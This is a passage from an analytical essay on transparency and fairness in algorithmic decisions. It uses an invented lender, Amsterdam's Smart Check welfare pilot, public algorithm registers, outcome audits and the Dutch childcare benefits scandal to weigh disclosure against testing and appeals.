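| Translation | It predicts repayment from income and postcode, and defines fairness as equal true positive rates | Why use the postcode, which is a proxy for ethnic group? |
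| Performance | It decided 785 of 1,000 cases correctly, with true positive rates of 90% for group A and 60% for group B | How does it know which refused applicants would have repaid? |
| Consistency | It proves that the same formula decided all 1,000 cases | Will the formula change next quarter? |

The lender's own figures show that it fails its standard. It approves only 150 of the 250 reliable borrowers in group B, and would have to approve 225 to match group A's rate. A real lender would also have to explain how it estimated these rates. One method is to lend to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and see how many repay.

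A lender that calculates every measure before choosing one as its standard can pick the most flattering, which here would be the similar repayment rates of approved borrowers in the two groups. Loi and colleagues expect the lender to give reasons for its choice, but a clever lender can think of reasons afterwards. That would be harder if it had to announce its standard before running the tests.

Loi and colleagues require the lender to state its choices and results so that the public can criticise them, but they do not require it to persuade everyone. The lender could therefore publish bad results, meet every requirement of design publicity, and still have a system that nobody should accept.

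### Can a good system justify its mistakes?

Even a well-designed system will refuse some people who would have repaid. Of the lender's 495 refusals, 130 are mistakes of this kind. Loi and colleagues use the work of the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that such decisions can still be just.

Rawls held that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions that officials administer impartially. He denied that we can tell whether a distribution is just merely by looking at it, for example by checking whether everyone has the same amount. He judged the institutions themselves by their general effect. Economic institutions, for instance, should do as much as possible for the worst-off. If they do, the shares that result from everyone's choices are just.

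Loi and colleagues apply this to algorithms as follows:

1. An algorithm is like an institution, and its goals and constraints play the part of the principles of justice.
2. Its measured performance shows whether it satisfies those principles well enough.
3. Some mistakes are unavoidable. The information needed for a perfect prediction may not exist, may cost too much, or may be wrong to collect. Some outcomes also depend on free choices that people have yet to make, such as whether a prisoner released on parole commits another crime.
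4. So if the goals are justifiable, the algorithm achieves them to a justifiable degree, and staff apply it consistently, then all its decisions are just, including the mistaken ones.

#### Asking for an exception

A refused applicant might accept that the system is good and still ask the lender to make an exception for her. Loi and colleagues reply that if everyone who wanted an exception got one, the system would no longer achieve its goals. For this lender, approving everyone it now refuses would reduce the share of approved applicants who repay from 83% to 55%.

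This is a good answer to someone who simply wants the loan. It is less convincing if the formula ignores evidence in her favour, such as ten years of punctual rent payments. The lender could adopt a rule that staff will reconsider anyone with such a record. Approving her would then be consistent, because anyone else in her position could get the same treatment. Consistency therefore rules out favours but allows appeals, as long as the lender makes appeals part of its procedure.

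The hospital that bypasses its treatment lottery for the head physician's son is clearly doing him a favour. Suppose ten patients, including the son, need the only available treatment. Nine will go without it even if the lottery is held, so the bypass does not increase that number. But it takes away the other nine patients' one-in-ten chance for an arbitrary reason, which Loi and colleagues consider incompatible with equal respect.

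#### Must the refused borrower accept the argument?

The lottery fits the argument better than the loan does. In a fair lottery nobody is the wrong winner, because only the draw determines who should win. In a criminal trial, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the court decides. Rawls called trials a case of *imperfect* procedural justice, and he considered convicting an innocent person a miscarriage of justice even if the court carefully followed the law. Lending is more like a trial than a lottery. An applicant who would have repaid can accept that the lender followed a reasonable procedure and still say that the lender reached the wrong result and owes her another review.

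Loi and colleagues could answer that whether she would repay depends on her future choices, so there was no right result for the lender to miss. This may be true of some borrowers, but it is hard to believe of someone with a secure job and no debts whom the lender refuses because she lives in the south.

The argument covers only systems whose design is justified, and this lender falls short of its own standard. An applicant from group B could add that the lender might easily have avoided its mistake by asking for her rent record. She could also ask what she gains from the system, since Rawls requires economic institutions to benefit the worst-off and the lender wants a profit. Loi and colleagues accept profit as a valuable goal in societies that rely on it to steer economic activity, but a person who cannot get a loan anywhere benefits little from that.

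The argument is strongest for a system that makes few mistakes, spreads them evenly and corrects those that people can demonstrate. Loi and colleagues leave open to public debate how many mistakes are too many.

### Staff, appeals and being heard

Buijsman also wants the public to be able to judge whether a system is legitimate. In 2024 he criticised common attempts to achieve this by describing how staff developed the system or by publishing how well the finished model performs.

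#### Good intentions without results

Buijsman's example of the first approach is an entry in Amsterdam's public register of algorithms. Amsterdam allows people to rent out their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time. The city used an algorithm to estimate which reports of illegal rentals were most likely to be true, so that inspectors could look into those first. The current version of the entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals* in the Dutch national register, has a passage headed "Performance" that gives no figures for accuracy. The city explains there that its type of model can approximate reality closely but may overfit, or learn quirks of the training data that do not carry over to new cases, so staff studied how complex the model should be.

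Buijsman points out that the text would fit a model that is right 60% of the time as well as one that is right 99% of the time. The city used the attribution method SHAP to show employees why a report scored high, ran workshops on the risks of algorithms and appointed someone to monitor the system, but readers cannot tell from the entry whether any of this worked. According to Buijsman, the version of the entry online in April 2024 announced research into bias during the pilot. The city has since stopped using the system, and the entry, last changed in September 2025, contains no findings about bias.

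#### Results without the people

Buijsman prefers the second approach, which he takes to include design publicity, but thinks it focuses too much on the model and neglects the staff who use it. In a pilot of software that recognises cardiac arrest during emergency calls, for example, call-takers ignored its warnings, so its accuracy made no difference to patients.

Staff can also undo a model's fairness. Suppose the lender improves its formula until it approves 90% of reliable borrowers in each group. Underwriters then review the refusals and approve 15 more reliable borrowers from group A and none from group B. The lender ends up approving 95% of reliable borrowers in group A and 90% in group B, so its final decisions fail the standard of equal true positive rates even though the formula meets it.

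Buijsman adds that people care about how an institution treats them as well as about the outcome. They want a chance to put their case and some sign that the decision-maker considered their needs, and they can't tell from an accuracy figure whether they will get either.

His alternative, *value-based transparency*, has five parts:

1. List the values that matter for the whole system, including its staff and procedures. The lender might list profit, equal treatment and the chance to contest a refusal.
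2. Say what each value means. The chance to contest a refusal might mean that applicants can correct mistakes quickly and at little cost.
3. Turn each value into a requirement that someone can check, such as answering every appeal within two weeks.
4. Report how well the system meets each requirement, and whether it continues to do so over time.
5. Explain where the values conflict and how the institution dealt with the conflict.

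For a fraud detection system, he suggests comparing false positive rates between groups separately for the algorithm and for the final decisions that staff make. The institution could also report how many mistaken accusations it corrected and how much harm they did.

Much of this fits within design publicity. The lender could declare appeals as one of its goals, define what a good appeal procedure is, and publish how it performs. Buijsman concedes that the principles of design publicity don't rule this out, but objects that Loi and colleagues neither ask for it nor include it in their examples. They do pay some attention to staff, since a person, not the software, causes the failure in the hospital lottery. But requiring staff to follow the software doesn't help when the software is wrong and somebody should overrule it. Buijsman's version is better on this point, because it would show how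 often staff overrule the system and whether they are right to do so.

Whether people are heard is harder to report. The lender could count appeals and successful appeals, but even answering every appeal within two weeks would not show that anyone had read the letters.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) also look beyond the model in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, which proposes a scorecard for formal audits. Its 56 criteria cover the data, the model, the code and the surrounding system. Because it is so long, the scorecard suits an auditor better than someone affected by a decision, such as a loan applicant.

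### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department disclosed much more than the holiday rental entry did. Between 2019 and 2023 it built and tested Smart Check, a system that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the system's history. Lighthouse Reports' technical companion piece, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, analyses the model.

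The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. An investigation can be distressing, because officials may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city chose a type of model that is relatively easy to interpret, gave it 15 inputs, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

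#### Choosing a measure

The city defined fairness as an equal *false positive share*, meaning that the people it wrongly flags should make up the same share of all applicants in each group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
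| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, shown in the second row, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, though the last row indicates the opposite.

These figures also show a drawback of the measure. They imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share in the second row to 13.7%, the result would have counted as perfectly fair, but the city would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant could reasonably object to that, and she could do so because the city had said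 which measure it used.

#### Correction, pilot and abandonment

The data scientists then reweighted the training cases. Among those that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse for the rest. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between the two groups, but it worsened the bias against full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

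In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than before instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing the right people to flag. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the training data. More than half of the past cases in those data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, so the cut-off was probably too low. An outsider who knew both figures could have predicted the problem, which is a good reason to disclose where training data come from. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

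In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city could hardly present the results as a success because it had set out its goals and its measure beforehand. The pilot is some evidence that testing a system against declared goals can stop a bad one, but it is a single case in an unusually careful city.

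#### Who saw the results

The public learned the detailed figures because journalists asked for them. The city handed over its documents and code at once, whereas in other investigations the same journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar material. Amsterdam may have been so open partly because it expected to look good. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city was confident at the time that it had designed a fair system. To protect applicants' privacy, the city later ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent them only the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement as a model for other audits, but notes that the journalists had to trust the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

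The public register gives a misleading impression of Smart Check. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the register entry for Smart Check, marks the system as out of use but still lists as advantages that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the system, and did not add the pilot's results.

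Disclosure also did not settle whether the city should have built Smart Check at all. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but opposed the whole project. In March 2022 the council called the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued. Design publicity would have given these critics better information, but no power to stop the pilot.

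After the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision. If officials measure only the software, they may replace a system whose faults are known with a human process whose faults get less attention. Publishing the same figures for both would allow a fairer comparison.

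### Model cards

Software developers have their own format for this kind of disclosure, the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints their template. Developers state what the model is for, which uses are out of scope, how they measured its performance, and which data they used. They also report results for separate groups, such as women or older people, and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

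A model card therefore provides much the same information as value, translation and performance transparency. It does not include proof of consistent use, which the model's developer could hardly provide because other organisations often use the model. The lender's card could show that the formula approves 60% of reliable borrowers in group B, but not whether the manager waived the cut-off for a cousin.

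In practice, many model cards are nearly empty. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual check of cards on a site where developers share models. About 74% had no information on evaluation, and 96% lacked the required details on bias, risks and limitations. The study also concluded that good documentation is not a reliable sign of a good model.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports better results for 100 cards on Hugging Face, the best-known such site. More than 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation measures, and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, though often only superficially. The two studies looked at different samples, and a passing mention of bias counts for less in the stricter one. Both suggest that developers more readily describe how a model works than whom it might harm.

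These results may give too pessimistic a view of lending and welfare systems, because many shared models are general-purpose tools whose developers do not know who will use them. A bank that adapts such a model knows its own applicants and could measure the effects on them, which it cannot rely on the developer to have done.

### Public algorithm registers

Governments keep registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and the Dutch national register followed in December 2022. The British government launched a reporting standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) cites a count of 69 active registers and similar collections worldwide by 2024.

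A register lets people find out that a system exists, which they need to know before they can ask about it. What else they can learn from it depends on the questions officials have to answer. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register had fields for the system's name and the responsible organisation, and most had one for a description. Only the American register had a field for how to appeal. Only the Dutch and American registers had fields for risks, and only the French and American ones had fields for external evaluation.

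Inventories that covered more topics were not always filled in more completely. The American inventory covered 21 of the 23 topics in the comparison, but on average officials had filled in only 55% of the fields. Argentina's was complete but covered only five topics. Das and Guha also compared the Dutch register with a European list of public-sector systems. They could match only nine of the 168 Dutch systems on the European list to the register's 1,507 entries. Differences in naming may have hidden some matches, but with so little overlap, neither list is likely to be close to complete.

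Amsterdam's entries in the national register have similar gaps. The municipality leaves the impact assessment field empty for about a third of the algorithms it classes as "impactful". One of these is a face comparison system, still in use, that checks whether people registering with the city are using a look-alike's documents.

A completed field may not reveal much either. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city, including its entry for Avola, software that helps caseworkers apply the rules on who can receive welfare. According to the entry, the city had assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but readers could not see the findings. The researchers obtained the rights assessment from city staff. Its answer to the question of how the city measured errors was that they happen but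 are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Publishing the assessment would have shown critics that the city had no error figures, but not how often Avola was wrong.

The study also included people who might use the register on citizens' behalf. Staff of civil society organisations wanted to know who had carried out the assessments and whether they applied to the current version of the software. Staff of the municipal ombudsman, who handles complaints against the city, cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked. One said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Only eight people took part, including four from the city, so their views may not be typical, but they differ enough to suggest that one short entry cannot serve everybody.

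Registers may do some good even if few citizens read them. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) notes that entries are often too general for people to assess or challenge a decision, but that registration also shapes how organisations behave. Earlier research that de Troya and colleagues cite found a "disciplinary effect", in which having to fill in an entry prompts officials to take stock of their algorithms and think about the risks. The effect would probably be stronger if the form required figures. Avola's staff could answer a question about errors without counting any. If the register had required an error rate for each group, they would have had to measure it or admit publicly that they had not.

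## Testing outcomes and allowing appeals instead of disclosure

When officials publish no error rates, outsiders can try to measure the results themselves. Some people think this is the better way to check group fairness anyway, because group fairness concerns how decisions affect each group. Others care most about giving people the power to overturn decisions. On either view, looking inside the system is useful only if it helps people measure results or overturn decisions.

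### Measuring results from outside

The COMPAS dispute shows that outsiders can test a system's outcomes without knowing its formula. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, but ProPublica could still compare defendants' scores with what they did later and count the mistakes for each racial group. ProPublica could not have worked out those error rates from the formula alone. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, adds that bias against a whole group is easier to detect than bias in one decision, which people can often explain away with a plausible argument.

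One kind of outside audit uses matched test cases, which are identical except for one feature. Walmsley gives an example that anyone could have tried. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", but Google Translate used to translate "o bir doktor" as "he is a doctor" and "o bir hemşire" as "she is a nurse". Only the occupation differed, so it must have determined the pronoun. Google later changed the tool to offer more than one translation.

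Suppose an auditor sends the invented lender pairs of applications with the same income and postcode, one from each ethnic group. The lender approves 66% of group A and 35% of group B, but it passes this test because its formula ignores ethnic group. If the pairs differ in postcode instead, and the income is at least €30,000 but below €45,000, the northerner gets the loan and the southerner does not. A matched test therefore detects the effect of the feature the auditor varies, but can miss a proxy held fixed.

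When a fixed formula makes the decisions, one pair with different answers shows that the feature matters. Human underwriters are less consistent, so a single split pair could be an accident. If postcode made no difference to them, each split pair would be equally likely to favour the north or the south. The chance that six split pairs would all favour the same side would then be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so six such pairs are good evidence that postcode matters.

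### How many decisions an auditor needs

An auditor can also work from records of real decisions, and compare the approval rates of the two groups. Suppose she draws *n* decisions at random from each group. Her measured gap will vary from sample to sample, and its standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

√[(0.66 × 0.34 + 0.35 × 0.65)/*n*] = √(0.452/*n*)

If she wants 95% confidence, she reports a gap only when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, since chance alone would produce such a result in just 5% of audits of a lender with no gap. Her sample might happen to show less than the true 31 points. To have an 80% chance of clearing the threshold anyway, she needs the true gap to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. This gives

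*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.452/0.31² ≈ 36.9

so she needs 37 decisions from each group, or 74 in all. For a 95% chance of detection, she needs 62 from each group.

This number is small because the gap is large. If the lender approved 61% of group B instead of 35%, she would need about 1,450 decisions from each group, which is more than the lender makes. Detecting a gap also takes fewer decisions than measuring it precisely. If a sample of 37 from each group showed a gap of 31 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 53 points.

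Many audits skip this step and compare the measured rates with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule. Ferrara argues that this produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. For example, if a lender approves half the applicants in each of two groups and the auditor samples ten from each, chance alone will push one group's rate below 80% of the other's in 56% of such audits. But approval rates of 66% and 54% satisfy the rule even if the lender has thousands of applicants and chance could not explain the difference.

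Small groups are common because auditors want to look at combinations of traits, such as older women from one ethnic minority. Ferrara proposes different statistical tests for small and large samples, and calculates the smallest disparity an audit can detect for a given group size. With 100 decisions from each group, for example, the lender's auditor could reliably detect a gap of about 19 points, but if she found nothing, she could not rule out a gap of 5 points.

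### What outside tests leave open

#### Causes

Testing outcomes can reveal a disparity without showing what caused it. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a researcher at Harvard, searched for 2,184 names that Americans associate with a particular race and recorded the adverts that Google's system placed on two websites. Edwards and Veale recount in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that names such as DeShawn and Jermaine brought up far more adverts suggesting an arrest record than names associated with white people did. On one of the sites, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to produce such an advert. Sweeney could not tell whether advertisers had chosen those names or Google's software had adjusted to what people clicked on. A regulator who wanted to stop the practice would need to know which had happened.

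Statistics can narrow down the possible causes of a disparity. Ferrara describes a method called CONDOR for auditing rankings when the scoring formula is secret. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected trait that the legitimate inputs can predict, then tests whether the remaining parts are related. If they are, the legitimate inputs cannot explain the whole disparity.

For the invented lender, the answer depends on which inputs the auditor treats as legitimate. If she accepts both income and postcode, they explain the whole gap, because applicants with the same income and postcode always get the same decision. If she accepts only income, much of the gap remains unexplained. She therefore has to decide whether postcode is a proper ground for refusing a loan before she can say whether the gap is unfair.

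#### Other cases and later versions

Outside tests may also fail to generalise. An auditor who tests postcodes only at an income of €50,000 will see the lender approve everyone and may conclude that postcodes do not matter. The same test at €40,000 would show every time that they do. She can try the whole range of two inputs, but not every combination of a hundred. Retraining can also make her results out of date.

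#### Protected traits

To compare groups, the auditor has to know who belongs to which. The lender does not record ethnic group, and the law may discourage it from starting. A rule against collecting this information is meant to prevent discrimination but can make it harder to prove. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that the Dutch data protection authority told journalists that collecting information about race and ethnicity is "almost always" banned.

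Guessing applicants' ethnic group from their postcode is a poor substitute for knowing it. An auditor who assumed that all northerners belong to group A and all southerners to group B would be right about 80% of the applicants. But she would actually be comparing the two regions, and if incomes do not depend on ethnic group, she would report a gap of about 52 points when the true gap is 31. The error is so large because the formula also uses postcode.

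#### Access

The table shows what an auditor could learn about the lender with each further kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Test applications only | Whether changing one input changes a decision |
| Records of real decisions, with ethnic groups | The approval rates of 66% and 35% |
| Incomes and postcodes as well | That northerners need €30,000 and southerners €45,000 |
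| Repayment records as well | That 82% of approved borrowers in group A repay, and 86% in group B |
| Internal documents as well | Why the lender rewards a northern postcode |

CONDOR needs roughly the access in the third row, since the auditor must have the inputs, the protected traits and the resulting ranking, but does not need the scoring formula. This is less access than she would have if the rule were published, but far more than that of an outsider who can only submit test cases. The records would still reveal a formula as simple as the lender's, but not the rule used by a neural network with many inputs.

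The organisation under audit often controls this access. A bank that checks identity documents will reject fictitious applicants, and its records are private. The journalists who tested Amsterdam's Smart Check had to trust the city's totals. A lender could hand over only the records that make it look fair, unless it has to prove cryptographically that they are genuine or a regulator can demand the originals.

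### Seeing a fault without the power to fix it

Even if an auditor overcomes all of this and publishes the lender's gap, the lender could ignore her. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* questions the assumption that people who can see a system can also govern it. One of the ten limitations of transparency it lists is that disclosure can be disconnected from power. Disclosure often relies on shaming those responsible, which works only if they are vulnerable to public exposure. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because data is so hard to trace to its source once it has entered their market. If misconduct continues after exposure, the public may become more cynical.

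Transparency also puts the work of oversight on individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do. An organisation can make this harder by disclosing too much, for instance by printing hundreds of reams of records in which the incriminating page is almost impossible to find. Disclosing one component may also draw attention away from the rest. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking at how people, data and software work together across a system, as well as looking inside it. At the lender, this would include the clerk who types in incomes and the manager who grants waivers.

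This argument is mainly conceptual, and its selected examples do not establish how often disclosure fails. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot only partly fits the argument. The pilot continued despite welfare recipients' objections, but an official with the authority to act ended it after seeing its results.

Edwards and Veale observe that in many well-known cases people wanted a system's action undone rather than explained. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, went to court to have Google remove a link that appeared in searches for his name. The link led to an old newspaper notice about a debt he had long since repaid, and he showed no interest in how the search engine had ranked it. Edwards and Veale concede that an explanation may well help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare. But in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which transparency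 gives people the illusion of a remedy when they need a substantive one.

Edwards and Veale also think individual rights are badly suited to harms that fall on groups. A woman with a Black-sounding name who sees an advert about arrest records cannot learn from her own case that such adverts follow a racial pattern. They would therefore have regulators and civil society organisations review whole systems for accuracy and bias, instead of leaving each person to bring their own challenge.

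### The right to challenge a decision

Walmsley tentatively suggests that people should be able to contest decisions even when nobody can fully explain them. He describes three ways to arrange this.

A person can review what the software recommends. A judge, for example, would treat a COMPAS score as one piece of evidence and weigh it against the defendant's own account. Before launch, designers can ask users whether the system seems accurate and fair. The software can also learn from successful challenges by treating each one as a sign of error, much as a music service learns from the songs a listener rejects.

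Walmsley acknowledges risks in these proposals. Human review takes time, and reviewers have biases of their own. Learning from complaints works for music because the listener and the service both want good recommendations, but every defendant has a reason to call their risk score too high. Walmsley suggests using signals that are harder to fake, such as how often parole boards overrule the software, or whether borrowers who were predicted to default repaid their loans. A lender could collect this repayment data only if it sometimes approved people its formula rejects.

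Appeals also help only those who appeal. The lender wrongly refuses 30 reliable borrowers in group A and 100 in group B. If a tenth of these borrowers in each group appealed and won, the approval rate for reliable borrowers would rise from 90% to 91% in group A and from 60% to 64% in group B. Thirteen people would get the loans they deserved, but the gap between the groups would shrink only from 30 percentage points to 27. People who want group fairness still need somebody to examine the records.

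### What a challenge has to work with

Walmsley is right that a borrower can say a result is wrong without understanding the formula. But she needs a specific claim to dispute, and a refusal without reasons doesn't include one.

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) generalise this reply. They agree that disclosure alone does not hold anyone to account, but regard it as the indispensable first step. Somebody then has to question the information, demand a justification and impose consequences if the answer is inadequate. When nothing happens after a disclosure, they blame weak institutions rather than transparency. Critics who abandon disclosure because it does not guarantee justice would deprive courts, parliaments and journalists of the material they work with.

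Busuioc and colleagues also care about who selects the information. An organisation that explains itself decides what to include, but raw documents and data leave it less room to choose. Few citizens can use such material, but lawyers, academics and campaigners can use it on their behalf. *Transparent to whom?* similarly concludes that without a critical audience nobody can hold algorithms accountable.

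These positions are closer than they first appear, because Ananny and Crawford also accept that seeing inside a system can provide insight and prompt further investigation. The practical disagreement is about what to provide first when time and political will are short. A case in which people had neither information nor power is a good test of this.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to look for inaccurate applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Staff built it by comparing past applications found to be correct with ones found to be incorrect. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, and the weights of these factors could change as it learned from further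 cases. The tax office approved low-scoring applications automatically. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones, and the office stopped paying those parents at once.

A missing signature or a late contribution was enough for the tax office to demand back all the benefits a family had received, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered as a result, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

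The model was only one of several causes. Amnesty International also blames harsh laws, rigid interpretations of them, and a requirement that fraud detection recover enough money to pay for itself. Even with fair scores, it would have been unreasonable to take back a year's benefits over a signature.

#### What the tax office hid

For years the public could not find out how the model worked or even that it existed. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The government later argued that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty International rejects that argument. Anyone who had seen a list of the inputs could have objected to the use of citizenship years earlier, without any outcome statistics.

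Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had that nationality. Publishing the model would not have revealed these searches, because they were not part of it, but an auditor who counted investigations by nationality would have noticed them.

The tax office also kept a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, which covered more than childcare benefits. The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the handling of nationality in the benefits case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It separately fined the ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

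#### What parents could not contest

The tax office had human reviewers, the first of the safeguards Walmsley suggests. But the officials who examined high-scoring applications received no information about why the score was high. When parents asked which details were wrong or which documents were missing, the tax office often did not answer. According to Busuioc and colleagues, it told parents who challenged decisions that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, and some officials reportedly justified decisions by saying they were made "because the algorithm said so".

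Much of what these parents needed had little to do with algorithms. A mother whose contract lacked a signature needed someone to tell her so. An official with the file in front of him could have done that, and she could have supplied the signature without knowing anything about risk scores. But to challenge the use of her nationality, she would first have had to learn that the model used it.

Even a clear explanation would not have been enough while the tax office could take back everything over a small mistake. Parents needed someone with the power to set aside a disproportionate penalty, and public warnings did not give anyone that power. The national ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in August 2017, and four advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly put people in financial trouble. According to Amnesty International,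 those responsible still took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem. This strongly supports Ananny and Crawford's claim that being able to see a fault is not the same as being able to correct it.

#### What the records showed

People outside the tax office could see some of the pattern. A daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost their benefits and almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds. The centre and a childminding agency reported their concerns to the data protection authority, which began an investigation, as DutchNews.nl reported in 2019. The centre's observation was a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of discrimination, because if nearly all the parents at the centre had foreign backgrounds, nearly all of those who lost benefits would have had them too, even if the tax office had picked families at random.

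A proper comparison required the tax office's own records. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, received so many complaints that it decided to demand access to these records, according to its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. The study, published in September 2022, covered 2014 to 2018 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). It found that the tax office's methods had particularly affected people of foreign origin. The trade publication Nextens reported that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud. An auditor with the same access could have looked for the disparity while the tax office was still stopping payments.

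When members of parliament asked why Surinamese and Caribbean Dutch people were over-represented among the victims, the government answered in a document of the Tweede Kamer (the lower house) that nobody had analysed why some backgrounds were more common. The citizenship input, the manual searches and the larger repayments demanded from poorer families could all have contributed, and totals for each group are not enough to separate their effects.

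The group figures nevertheless helped individual parents. According to Nextens, the study means that the tax office must now prove, in each complaint of discrimination, that it did not discriminate, so a parent no longer has to reconstruct what a secret model did with her application. Outcome testing helped her more than an explanation of her score might have, but only because an official body could compel the tax office to hand over its records and the law attached a consequence to the result.

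Access has not ended the arguments about the tax office's software. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes a later investigation by the data protection authority into algorithms that the office uses for tasks such as checking tax returns. Journalists reported that more than 50 of them were illegal. The tax office called this exaggerated, because in its letter the authority only "questions" whether they comply with the law. NL Times reports that the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism has recommended a temporary halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place.

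## Can explanations reveal discrimination?

An explanation should show whether a model relies on a protected trait or on an input that should not affect the decision, whereas outcome statistics can reveal a gap between groups without showing its cause. The best argument for using explanations to look for discrimination comes from cases like that of the Dutch tax office, whose risk model used citizenship. If Dutch parents had known this, they could have objected years earlier.

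Explanations sometimes reveal discrimination. Wachter and colleagues computed counterfactuals for law students, which showed that their neural network used race. But race was one of the network's inputs, and most lenders know not to include it.

### Inputs that stand in for a trait

The invented lender can truthfully explain all 495 of its refusals by income and postcode. Because the formula does not use ethnic group, an attribution method gives ethnic group a share of zero, and no counterfactual mentions it. An auditor who searched every refusal letter for signs of ethnic discrimination would find none, even though the lender approves 90% of the reliable borrowers in group A and only 60% of those in group B.

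Letters that mention the postcode do contain a clue, because postcodes are a well-known proxy. Other proxies are harder to recognise. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people associate with four ethnic groups and two sexes. The resulting 4,000 versions had no names, and all the versions for a given job had the same qualifications. Language models could still identify the intended ethnic group and sex, with scores above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They inferred ethnicity mainly from languages, and sex mainly from hobbies and activities, such as building custom PCs or baking pastries. The 18 models in the study also tended to favour résumés with the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. If an explanation listed building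 PCs as a strength, the model would appear to be rewarding technical skill, even though the hobby is also a marker of sex.

Removing the most obvious proxies may not be enough to hide a candidate's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes a test with 620 résumés that all listed the same languages. Nine models could still infer the candidates' background from the rest of the text, with an overall success rate of 76%.

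### Different base rates

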